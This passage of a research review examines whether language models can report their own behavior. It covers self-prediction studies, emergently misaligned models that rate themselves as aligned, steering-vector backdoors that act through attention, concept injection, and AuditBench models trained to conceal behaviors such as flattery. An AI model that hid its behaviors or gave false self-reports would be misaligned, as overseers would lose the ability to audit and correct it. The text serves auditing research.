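where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, other models' behavior accounts for 44% of the reliable variation, and the remaining 56% is specific to the model.

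Only about 4% of the variation in accuracy on exam questions was model-specific, because the same subjects were hard for all the models. A model that describes its own accuracy in generic terms therefore misses almost nothing. For breaking airline policy, about 97% of the variation was model-specific. The models predicted this slightly better when asked about themselves (correlation 0.11) than about AI agents in general (−0.09), but each correlation came from only seven situations, too few to draw a conclusion.

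The evaluation of demographic bias is more informative because about three-quarters of the reliable variation was model-specific and each correlation used 33 comparisons between groups of people. Yet the models scored 0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

These results leave room for some self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behavior, the models' predictions about themselves still correlated with their own behavior at 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and giving in to pushback. But a model might get the same result by noticing something in the test questions that affects many models but happened not to affect the ones in the average. A model may also be unable to describe some of its quirks, so the model-specific share is an upper limit on what it could report.

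### Why models make themselves look better

Asking a model about itself did change the rates it gave. On the six evaluations in which a high rate meant harmful behavior, the rates models gave for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general. With the exact test questions, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is better, models rated themselves higher than other AI agents.

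The generic question reduced this bias, but the answers to it were no more accurate overall. Models' estimates of how often they would choose wrong answers that earned more points were 2 percentage points too low, and their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, when models were given only a description of the situation, their average error was 25 points on the question about themselves and 27 on the generic question.

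The two questions also seem to produce different kinds of answers. When asked "would you", a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and predict a rate of zero. When asked the same question about a typical assistant, it estimates how often the behavior happens. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero. Changing only the subject of the question reduced that share to 49%.

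The many zeros could mean that the models had self-knowledge they did not report. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing subjects. The model receives a list of behaviors and gives only the number it would engage in. Comparing answers to lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives an estimate of how often the model would engage in it. These estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behavior (−0.09 to 0.10), so asking indirectly did not reveal accurate self-knowledge.

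### Training a model on its own record

Models may describe themselves generically because nothing in their training rewards more specific descriptions. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict how often they answered yes to various kinds of questions. They then tested whether the models could predict how much more readily they endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant saying yes rather than no. This varied greatly between models, so generic knowledge is of little use for predicting it.

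The correlation between predicted and actual behavior on 40 categories left out of the training rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Google's Gemma and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek. So models can learn to make narrow, self-specific predictions. But the training also changed the behavior they were predicting. After fine-tuning, Qwen's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. A developer could measure the new behavior and train the model again, but that might change the behavior again.

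The improvement carried over to only some other evaluations. The correlation between Gemma's predicted and actual demographic bias rose by 0.41. But the training also made Gemma more typical, which raised the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's by 0.12, so only the remaining 0.29 could reflect better self-knowledge. The four models did not consistently get better at describing their exam accuracy or how they responded to pushback.

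Predicting individual replies was a separate skill from reporting general behavior. Fine-tuning Llama on 30,000 examples that asked about a property of its next reply, such as the second word, raised its accuracy on such questions from 46% to 74%. But its reports of how often it behaved in various ways hardly improved, with the average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19.

That kind of training comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), which also introduced a way to test for privileged access. One model learns to predict its own behavior, and a second model learns to predict the first model's behavior from a record of it. In those experiments, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to treating this result as evidence of privileged access. Models are better at predicting models that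 resemble them, and every model resembles itself most, so similarity alone could explain the advantage.

Later results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen and Llama models learned to predict each other as well as they learned to predict themselves. Zeng and colleagues also improved models' predictions through training, but did not consistently find that models had an advantage in predicting themselves. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behavior more than explanations written by models from other families, including stronger models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models predicted how interventions on their own internal activity would change their output better than other models did.

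The studies that found an advantage mostly concern particular answers or computations, and a model may be able to use its own processing of the prompt to report these. Blandfort and Pawar saw possible signs of this when they gave models exam questions and asked them to predict how another, named model would do. The predictions fit the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The predicting model may have worked through the questions itself, whichever model it was asked about. The result was preliminary, and a related pattern disappeared in the final test data.

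### Why implanted preferences give a different result

Two differences may reconcile these findings with the experiments on fictitious characters, in which models reported random preference weights far more accurately than untrained copies did. Those models had trained on thousands of examples that all displayed preferences of one simple form. The preferences also belonged to characters, so any tendency of the models to describe themselves favorably would not have affected the reports.

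Blandfort and Pawar asked about habits that nobody deliberately implanted, such as how often a model lies under pressure in one situation compared with another. These habits come from a mixture of training, much of it similar for all assistants, and a model can describe them moderately well from general knowledge. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can report a specific association it learned from concentrated training while having little knowledge of how its ordinary behavior differs from that of other models.

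An unknown quirk that a developer is looking for may have come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, or it may have arisen gradually from many kinds of data. A model may be able to report the first kind, but the experiments give less reason to expect this of the second. It would help to combine the two methods in one experiment. Researchers could train a model to abandon correct answers 60% of the time, then ask how often it does this and how often AI assistants in general do. If it answered 60% for both, the training would have changed how it represents assistants in general.

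### Models that become harmful

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is useful for studying reports because the change is large, it distinguishes the fine-tuned model from other assistants, and the training examples do not describe it.

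In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves would follow such a change in both directions. They fine-tuned copies of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, some on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the effects by training on the same questions and tasks with correct answers and secure code.

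The researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke stereotypes, dangerous advice and other harmful replies. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another model's rating of the most harmful answer became the score. For the self-ratings, the models judged themselves on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. They did so by choosing a word, giving a number, rating their agreement, or answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. All the scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst:

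| Training data | Measure | Original models | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-rating | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-ratings rose and fell with harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The models saw no examples of their own behavior when they rated themselves. The same original model rated itself very differently after each stage of training, and a fixed idea of how assistants behave could not have produced these changes.

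After corrective training, self-ratings matched behavior much less closely in the smaller trivia models. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.56, even though their self-ratings had also dropped. A developer who used those self-ratings to check whether the training had worked could be falsely reassured.

Vaugrante and colleagues also did not ask the models to rate AI systems in general. Harmful training might make a model describe everything as more harmful, itself included. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives some evidence for this. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice typically rated other models' harmless answers about two points too high on a five-point harmfulness scale.

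### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion weights, on six harmful datasets. They showed each fine-tuned model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. On 87% to 93% of the test questions, these models also gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

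The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned description, even though they had given at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The researchers call the models whose descriptions match their behavior "coherent-persona" models and the others "inverted-persona" models. They found the same division, though less sharp, when they trained Llama 3.1 on the six datasets.

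The measure of harm makes the insecure-code model look worse than it may be. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, independently on each try. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A model could therefore score 65% while answering harmlessly nine times out of ten, and its report that it more closely resembled the aligned system would be correct. This explanation is less convincing for the models trained on legal and security advice, which scored about as high as the models that described themselves as misaligned.

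Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. One of the two answers was always harmful and the other harmless. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was among its most harmful, but did no better than chance when its own answer was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was among its most harmful.

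A model could produce these results without recognizing its own writing, by choosing whichever answer fit its description of itself. A model that always chose the harmful answer would claim all its harmful answers and none of its harmless ones. The results therefore confirm that the models described themselves consistently, but they are weak evidence that the models knew what they had written.

The researchers examined how these descriptions relate to harmful behavior inside the models. They averaged the models' internal activity during harmful answers and subtracted the average during harmless ones, which gives a direction in the space of activity. They found a second direction by comparing self-ratings as misaligned with self-ratings as aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in every model, so they were nearly independent. This fits the idea that training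 can change behavior without changing the self-description to match.

The independence of the directions does not explain why only three models had mismatched descriptions, because the directions were just as independent in the three whose descriptions matched. The comparison was also between different tasks, and activity during an answer about gender equality may differ from activity during a self-rating for many reasons. Even two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will usually be almost independent. A more informative test would be to alter the activity linked to harmful behavior and check whether the self-rating changes.

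### Whether the report only expresses a character

A model might call itself misaligned because it is playing a character who would say so. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users talk to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

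This persona explanation can account for the coherent models without assuming that they consult their behavior or anything else about themselves. A model trains on examples in which the Assistant gives reckless financial advice. Someone who gives such advice is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. That character gives harmful answers to other questions and, when asked, describes itself as a malicious AI would.

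The same idea may explain why reports about ordinary behavior are so generic. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that if a model has a "self" at all, it is the Assistant character that developers trained into it. Developers generally want a helpful and honest assistant, so different models would give similar, flattering descriptions of that character even when their behavior differed. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models given an agreeable persona described themselves as more agreeable, but their behavior changed little.

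The inverted models are harder to explain. If the training made them malicious characters, they should have described themselves as malicious. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets may strengthen the traits that produce harmful behavior without much affecting the traits that govern self-description. That is possible, but it weakens the explanation, because a single character no longer determines both behavior and self-description. In the forum version of *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully it explains assistants' behavior.

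Harmful training may not produce a coherent character. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most no longer named their developer reliably and gave many different kinds of answer. In nearly every case, the models' ability to recognize their own news summaries also fell to about chance. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training destabilizes the aligned character instead of replacing it with a coherent bad one. As further evidence, they report that training models on random answers about which summaries were their own made the misalignment worse.

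The conflict with Weckauff and colleagues' findings is smaller than it appears. Both groups trained the same Qwen model on risky financial advice and bad medical advice. But the news summaries did not differ in harmfulness, so a model could not identify its own summary by choosing the one that suited a malicious character. A model may reliably choose harmful descriptions of itself and still be confused about who made it or what it wrote.

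A report that only expresses a character can still be useful evidence. When the same character produces both the harmful answers and the harmful self-description, each helps predict the other. The report is also specific to the model if other models would describe themselves differently. But a developer can rely on it only when training changes the character and the behavior together.

For this reason, a bad self-report may be worth more than a good one. Suppose half of a developer's models are harmful, half of the harmful ones choose the misaligned description, and the harmless ones never do. A model that chooses the misaligned description is then certainly harmful. The probability that a model is harmful when it chooses the aligned description is

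$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

so the reassuring answer lowers the probability only from one half to one third. The assumption that half of harmful models call themselves misaligned matches Weckauff and colleagues' six datasets, but another collection of datasets could give a very different share.

A developer can learn more by asking the model to rate itself and comparing the rating with the original model's. The inverted models always chose the aligned description, but on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned) they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original Qwen model rated itself 0.04. As with the coins, a finer measure detected a change that did not show in the preferred answer.

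## How a correct report can come about

A model may both give harmful advice and call itself harmful because it is playing a malicious character. Its self-description is then correct, even though the model never examined its advice. A model can reach a correct report in at least three other ways, which differ in what happens to the report when the behavior changes.

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to prefer risky gambles, and the model answers "I am risk-seeking" when asked. It may have reached this answer by inspection, in which one part of the model registers the state behind the preference and the report describes what that part registered. It may have used simulation, working out internally what it would choose if offered a gamble and then describing that choice. It may have retrieved a self-description that fine-tuning happened to install, as Model B did. Or fine-tuning may have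 caused a single shift in all of the model's processing toward the idea of risk, which makes risky options more attractive and the word "risk" more probable.

### A thought experiment

Four hypothetical models all prefer risky gambles and say so, but each arrives at its report by a different one of these routes. Their answers are identical, so an engineer runs three tests to tell them apart, restoring each model to its original state after every test. In the first test, the engineer removes whatever makes the model prefer risk. In the second, the engineer leaves the preference alone but reverses the last step of choosing, so that the model takes the option it prefers less. In the third, the engineer changes nothing and asks the model to describe a stranger who keeps all her savings in the bank.

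| Route to the report | Preference removed | Last step of choosing reversed | Asked about the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Stops calling itself risk-seeking | Still calls itself risk-seeking | Calls her cautious |
| Simulation | Stops calling itself risk-seeking | Calls itself cautious | Calls her cautious |
| Stored self-description | Still calls itself risk-seeking | Still calls itself risk-seeking | Calls her cautious |
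| Single shift | Stops calling itself risk-seeking | Still calls itself risk-seeking | Leans toward calling her a risk-taker |

A simulated choice passes through the same last step as a real one, so the simulating model's report matches its behavior even when the engineer reverses that step. The inspecting model reads its preference before that step, so its report still describes the preference correctly but no longer matches its behavior.

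Real models may combine these routes, and engineers can't yet make such clean changes to something as complex as a preference. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of the parts that produce choices with the parts that produce reports could reveal a stored self-description. It would not distinguish the other routes from one another, because in all of them choices and reports share parts.

### How people infer their own reasons

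Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behavior by inferring a likely cause from general ideas about why people do things, without having observed the actual cause. In one of their experiments, people memorized pairs of words, some of which affected their later answers. For example, people who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson asked these people which pairs had influenced them, and asked outsiders to guess which pairs would have an influence. The two groups gave similar answers, and neither group's answers matched the real effects.

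Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give the example of someone who has read that people judge how common things are by how easily examples come to mind. That person can correctly say "I'm probably doing that now" without noticing anything about their own thinking. A model that retrieves a stored self-description can be correct in much the same way.

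Simulation also involves inference, but from better evidence. Someone who wonders whether they are cautious might imagine being offered a bet, find that they would refuse it, and conclude that they are cautious. An observer who saw them refuse would conclude the same, but only the person has access to the imagined refusal. A model could therefore infer its own traits, much as Nisbett and Wilson describe, and still use evidence about them that an observer lacks.

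### Evidence for a single shift

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues looked for the change that lets a fine-tuned model state what its training data only implied. They trained adapters for Google's Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, on three of the tasks described earlier: choosing between gambles, locating hidden cities and computing unnamed functions.

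As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. An adapter adds something to these numbers, and what it adds can differ from token to token. Wang and colleagues measured what single-layer adapters added at 40 positions, half in a training example about a gamble and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared all 780 pairs of additions by cosine similarity and found that nearly all lay along the same line, so the adapter was doing much the same thing to both texts.

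They then tried doing without the adapter and adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector $v$, to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + v$$

Steering vectors trained for this purpose worked at least as well as adapters on questions about risk, cities and functions. For cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only where the code name appeared. Vectors extracted from the adapters also worked, though less reliably.

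In a model trained to be cautious, the extracted vector made certain words more probable, including "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. The top ten also included "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many tasks, so a vector that activates the concept changes both the model's choices and how it describes itself. They call this a fuzzy hypothesis. It is complicated by their finding that vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points pointed in noticeably different directions, which suggests that the concept does not correspond to one particular direction.

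*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* extends the test to two other habits. In one, the model writes insecure code. In the other, it plays a game in which it tries to get its partner to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself. The researchers then asked each model about its habit or its word. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described what the model had learned:

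| What the researchers added | Risky gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Constant vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Constant vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The constant vectors recovered most of the effect, but the design makes part of this result unsurprising. For any input $x$, a rank-1 adapter with column $b$ and row $a$ adds

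$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\, b$$

This is always a multiple of $b$, the only direction the adapter could add, so the experiment could test only whether the multiple needed to vary with the text. Wang and colleagues' finding is more informative because their adapters had rank 64 and could have added many directions.

The vectors were also specific to their subjects, as one would expect if a single shift produced the reports. When the researchers added the risk vector and asked about code, only about 20% of the answers described the code as insecure. The code vector produced answers about risk only about 10% of the time. Training therefore does not seem to have switched on a general ability in the model to describe itself.

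The one-word question about risk and safety could not distinguish self-knowledge from a mere tendency to say "risk". Asking about a cautious stranger would help tell the two apart.

A single shift also cannot explain the most detailed reports. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported five weights for each of 100 characters, and applying the same shift to every character could not make one like high ceilings and another dislike them. The models would need something closer to a separate shift for each character, triggered by the character's name, like the vectors that Wang and colleagues added at the code names of cities. This is a guess, since neither group tested it on preferences.

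### What this predicts for triggers

Wang and colleagues found that adding a constant vector can give a model a backdoor. This surprised them, because a constant push toward risk seems like it should make a model take risks all the time. They trained the vector to make the model choose risky gambles when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise, and always added it at the last token. The model chose correctly on almost all new prompts of the same kind, with and without the trigger.

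They suggest that the vector works through attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The current position produces a query $q$, each earlier token $j$ has a key $k_j$, and a higher value of $q \cdot k_j$ means that the model draws more on token $j$. If the steering vector changes the query by $\delta$, the score of each token becomes

$$(q + \delta) \cdot k_j$$

A suitable $\delta$ raises the trigger's score much more than the scores of other tokens. When the trigger is present, the model takes in information from it that happens to push the output toward risk. When it is absent, the altered query has nothing to match. In a preliminary check, the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, and the trigger stopped working.

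If this is right, the vector is now closer to an instruction to look for a certain phrase, and no longer represents risk. When a question omits the phrase, the vector need not make the word "risk" more probable in the answer. A single shift should therefore let models report general tendencies much more easily than backdoors. Wang and colleagues' models did fail to report their backdoors, scoring lower than the original model on questions about them. But models with ordinary adapters also failed, so the experiment does not show that constant vectors caused the failure. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on the same task.

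### Privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example of privileged access, because a person can know they are hungry without watching their own behavior. *Looking Inward* similarly defines a model as having introspected on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

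The researchers asked about small properties of answers, such as the second character or whether a number was even. After training, Llama 3.1 predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while the more capable GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. When the test was about GPT-4o's behavior, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater ability can't explain the advantage.

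The researchers also changed a model's behavior to see whether its predictions would change too. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were predictions. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Most of the predictions were still wrong, but this is evidence that the model did not rely purely on a stored self-description, which would have kept producing the old answers.

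The pattern of successes and failures fits simulation better. A model can internally produce a word before answering, but not a whole story, and the models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared for a more general habit, whether a model changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

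Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), require only that an introspective report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. In response, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue for a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, and the fever caused the answer, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

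Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Comsa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it. Since none did better than chance, the test is weak evidence about states that models can report. It does show how easily a model's report about itself can come from the style of its text instead.

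Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared each model with others that had nearly identical knowledge, to rule out similarity as the explanation for such an advantage. They found no evidence that a model's answers about language predicted the probabilities it assigned to text better than the similar models' answers did.

Many reports that a model could produce by simulating itself don't count as privileged, because a privileged report must take less effort than an observer would need to learn the same thing. *Looking Inward* acknowledges, for example, that a third party can learn the second character of a model's answer by running the model. Reports of learned preferences might still count. An observer would need to see many choices to work out the five weights of one of Plunkett and colleagues' models, while the model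 gives all five in a single answer.

### A representation of one's own states

For Singh and colleagues, introspection requires a second-order computation as well as privileged access. In such a computation, the report comes from a representation of another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". Every answer a model gives depends on its internal states, including answers that nobody calls introspection. For example, a model uses an internal representation of a film review when it classifies the review as positive.

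An ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model that produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size would resemble the ordinary program. It could be right nearly every time without representing anything about its own processing.

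Singh and colleagues then reexamined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. Given some labeled sentences, the model could label new ones, apparently by reading its own activations. But simple classifiers that received only the words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups so that they were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

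They found the same problem in an experiment on conflicting information, for example when a prompt says that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its internal processing favored each answer. It was right 42% to 54% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time. The models could have used their internal states in both experiments, but they did not need to do so to succeed.

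The other control concerns concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt repeatedly told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 often reported these as injections too. Even when the models were given the option to answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they did not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

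This suggests that the models detected something unusual but could not identify it as a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, which may do better. They also acknowledge that a model could monitor its states without being able to identify where they came from, and that passing their test would not prove that a model had a second-order representation.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside the models. It identifies internal components, a "gate" and a "router", that affect whether a model reports an injection and which position in the text it names. When the gate was off, supplying the position information did not restore the report, so something regulates the report separately from the information it needs. But a gate could respond to the size of a signal, as the rule in Singh and colleagues'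 example does, without representing what the signal is about.

### Noticing a state and knowing a habit

A model may detect an injection without identifying what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models. Qwen3 reported an injection in up to 54% of usable trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who correctly sense that something has happened but invent a story about what it was. Even the reports of injection should be treated with some caution, because at one setting that produced many of them, Qwen3 also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

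An injected concept is an event in the model's current processing, whereas a learned association is a disposition that may have no effect on the activations when someone asks about it. A person may notice that their heart is racing without knowing that dogs always have this effect on them, or may know that they fear dogs while feeling calm. Similarly, a model with a backdoor has nothing unusual to notice until the trigger appears, so the ability to detect injections would not help it answer a question about the backdoor.

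The newest studies make both positive and negative injection results harder to interpret. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight models with up to 15 billion weights, and none did better than chance at reporting whether its computation had been altered. Yet a simple classifier could identify the alterations from the activations 96% and 75% of the time in the two models whose interventions Ferrara had calibrated most carefully. A model fine-tuned to report such changes judged all 200 test trials correctly. The activations contained the information, but the other models lacked a connection between it and their answers.

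However, failure under one set of conditions may not mean much. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. A version of OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights was right 90% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 38% when they made it six layers later. Success may not mean much either, because a change to the activations leaves such an obvious trace that a model can report it without much access to the rest of its processing. Even in an untrained network, a classifier could find the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

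Tang and colleagues had found that their models' reports of a single unit often did not reflect direct changes to it. To make the reports depend on the unit, they inserted random values into it during training and trained the model to report those values. The model's reports then followed both the inserted and the natural activity, and improved most on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the ability did not extend to units that were not part of the training. A developer could perhaps use this method for a state that someone has already identified, but it is little help in finding an unknown habit.

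### Which routes matter to an auditor

An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves mostly needs its reports to change when its behavior changes, so the main danger is stored self-descriptions. After corrective training, a model might go back to describing itself as harmless while continuing to do harm. The auditor can check for this by fine-tuning the model on examples that change its behavior but contain no self-descriptions, then asking again. The check is imperfect because fine-tuning can also install a new self-description, so changing the internal state directly is better where researchers know how to do it.

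Simulation adds little when the auditor can describe a situation, because they can usually put the model in it and see what it does. Simulation might help when the real situation would be expensive or dangerous to stage, but those situations often involve long sequences of actions, which models seem unable to simulate in a single step. A model also cannot simulate its response to a trigger that nobody has mentioned.

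A single shift, like a change of persona, can alter a model's choices and self-descriptions together, which makes it more useful to an auditor than to someone looking for self-knowledge. The auditor should also ask the model about other people and other AI systems, to check that it hasn't started describing everyone as reckless.

Whether a report comes from a second-order representation matters mainly to a theory of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues mention the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. One can read the temperature from the strip without deciding whether it represents anything. The distinction would matter in practice if second-order representations made reports more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Singh and colleagues expect a real representation of "my processing is abnormal" to respond to many kinds of abnormality, and an auditor can test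 for that by trying kinds that are new to the model.

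## Knowledge a model has but does not state

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to pick the cheaper of two flats. When asked what it looks for in a flat, the model answers that it weighs every feature equally. The model has failed to report its preference, but its answer alone does not show why. If the model has knowledge of the preference but did not state it, another question or a better tool might reveal it.

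### Four reasons for a failed report

A model may fail to report a preference because it never learned it. If the cheaper flat in the training examples was usually also the smaller one, the model may have learned to prefer small flats and have no preference about price to report.

A model may have knowledge that it cannot state. For example, at checkpoint 1,000, the model that Atkinson and colleagues studied seemed to store its preferences in layers too late to influence its descriptions.

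The question may not have drawn out the knowledge. An open question gives few cues, and a model may leave out something it is unsure of, as a cautious person might in a memory test.

Finally, developers may have trained the model to withhold the knowledge. Researchers do this on purpose when they build models to test auditing methods. It can also be a side effect, as when developers train an assistant to say that it has no preferences.

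| Possible reasons | Observation that would tell them apart |
|---|---|
| Absent or out of reach | If flats differ only in price, a model whose preference is out of reach still picks the cheaper one |
| Absent or missed by the question | If the question was at fault, a choice between two worded statements gets the right answer more often than it does from an untrained copy |
| Absent or withheld | If the model is withholding the preference, a copy saved before it learned to do so reports it |
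| Out of reach or missed by the question | If the preference is out of reach, easier questions fail too, but training it into earlier layers may make it reportable |
| Out of reach or withheld | If the preference is out of reach, the earlier copy fails as well |
| Missed by the question or withheld | If the model is withholding the preference, the earlier copy answers the same question correctly |

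In these observations, a successful report is more informative than a failed one. An eleventh question might bring out a preference that the first ten did not, and a model can fail to report a preference for more than one reason.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models that can fail to report a learned behavior for more than one reason at once. They gave each model one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned from documents that described the behavior, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to admit their behavior. Before this step, the models taught from documents often admitted their behavior when asked, but most of those taught from demonstrations did not reliably admit theirs.

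Training in concealment therefore explains why the models taught from documents stopped admitting their behavior. Most of the other models were already failing to admit theirs before that training, for another reason. They probably did not lack the behavior, because all the models showed their behavior more strongly than the original model did. The models taught from documents had an advantage because they had read descriptions of themselves, which they may have repeated.

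Other research has found a similar difference between stored text and learned behavior. Developers often give a model a "skill", a document that explains how to handle some kind of task, and they can train an adapter to have the same effect. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the documents by training a second small adapter, a "writer", that makes the adapted model write out its own document. When training had stored the document's text, the writers recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions in skills that were not in their training data. They recovered at most 1.5% when the adapter for a different skill was attached, so the instructions must have come from the right adapter.

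When an adapter had learned only from answers that the document had shaped, the trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. The adapter may never have learned some of the missing instructions, because an instruction that never changed an answer would leave nothing to learn. It may have held others that the writers could not recover. Swadha and colleagues also had an AI agent compare a model's behavior with and without an adapter of this kind and write instructions based on the differences. A similar search without the adapter did as well when the behavior was easy to guess, but the instructions for behavior that nobody could have guessed came from the adapter. An adapter can therefore hold information that shows in the model's behavior but that a trained writer would probably miss.

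### Training one adapter to describe many models

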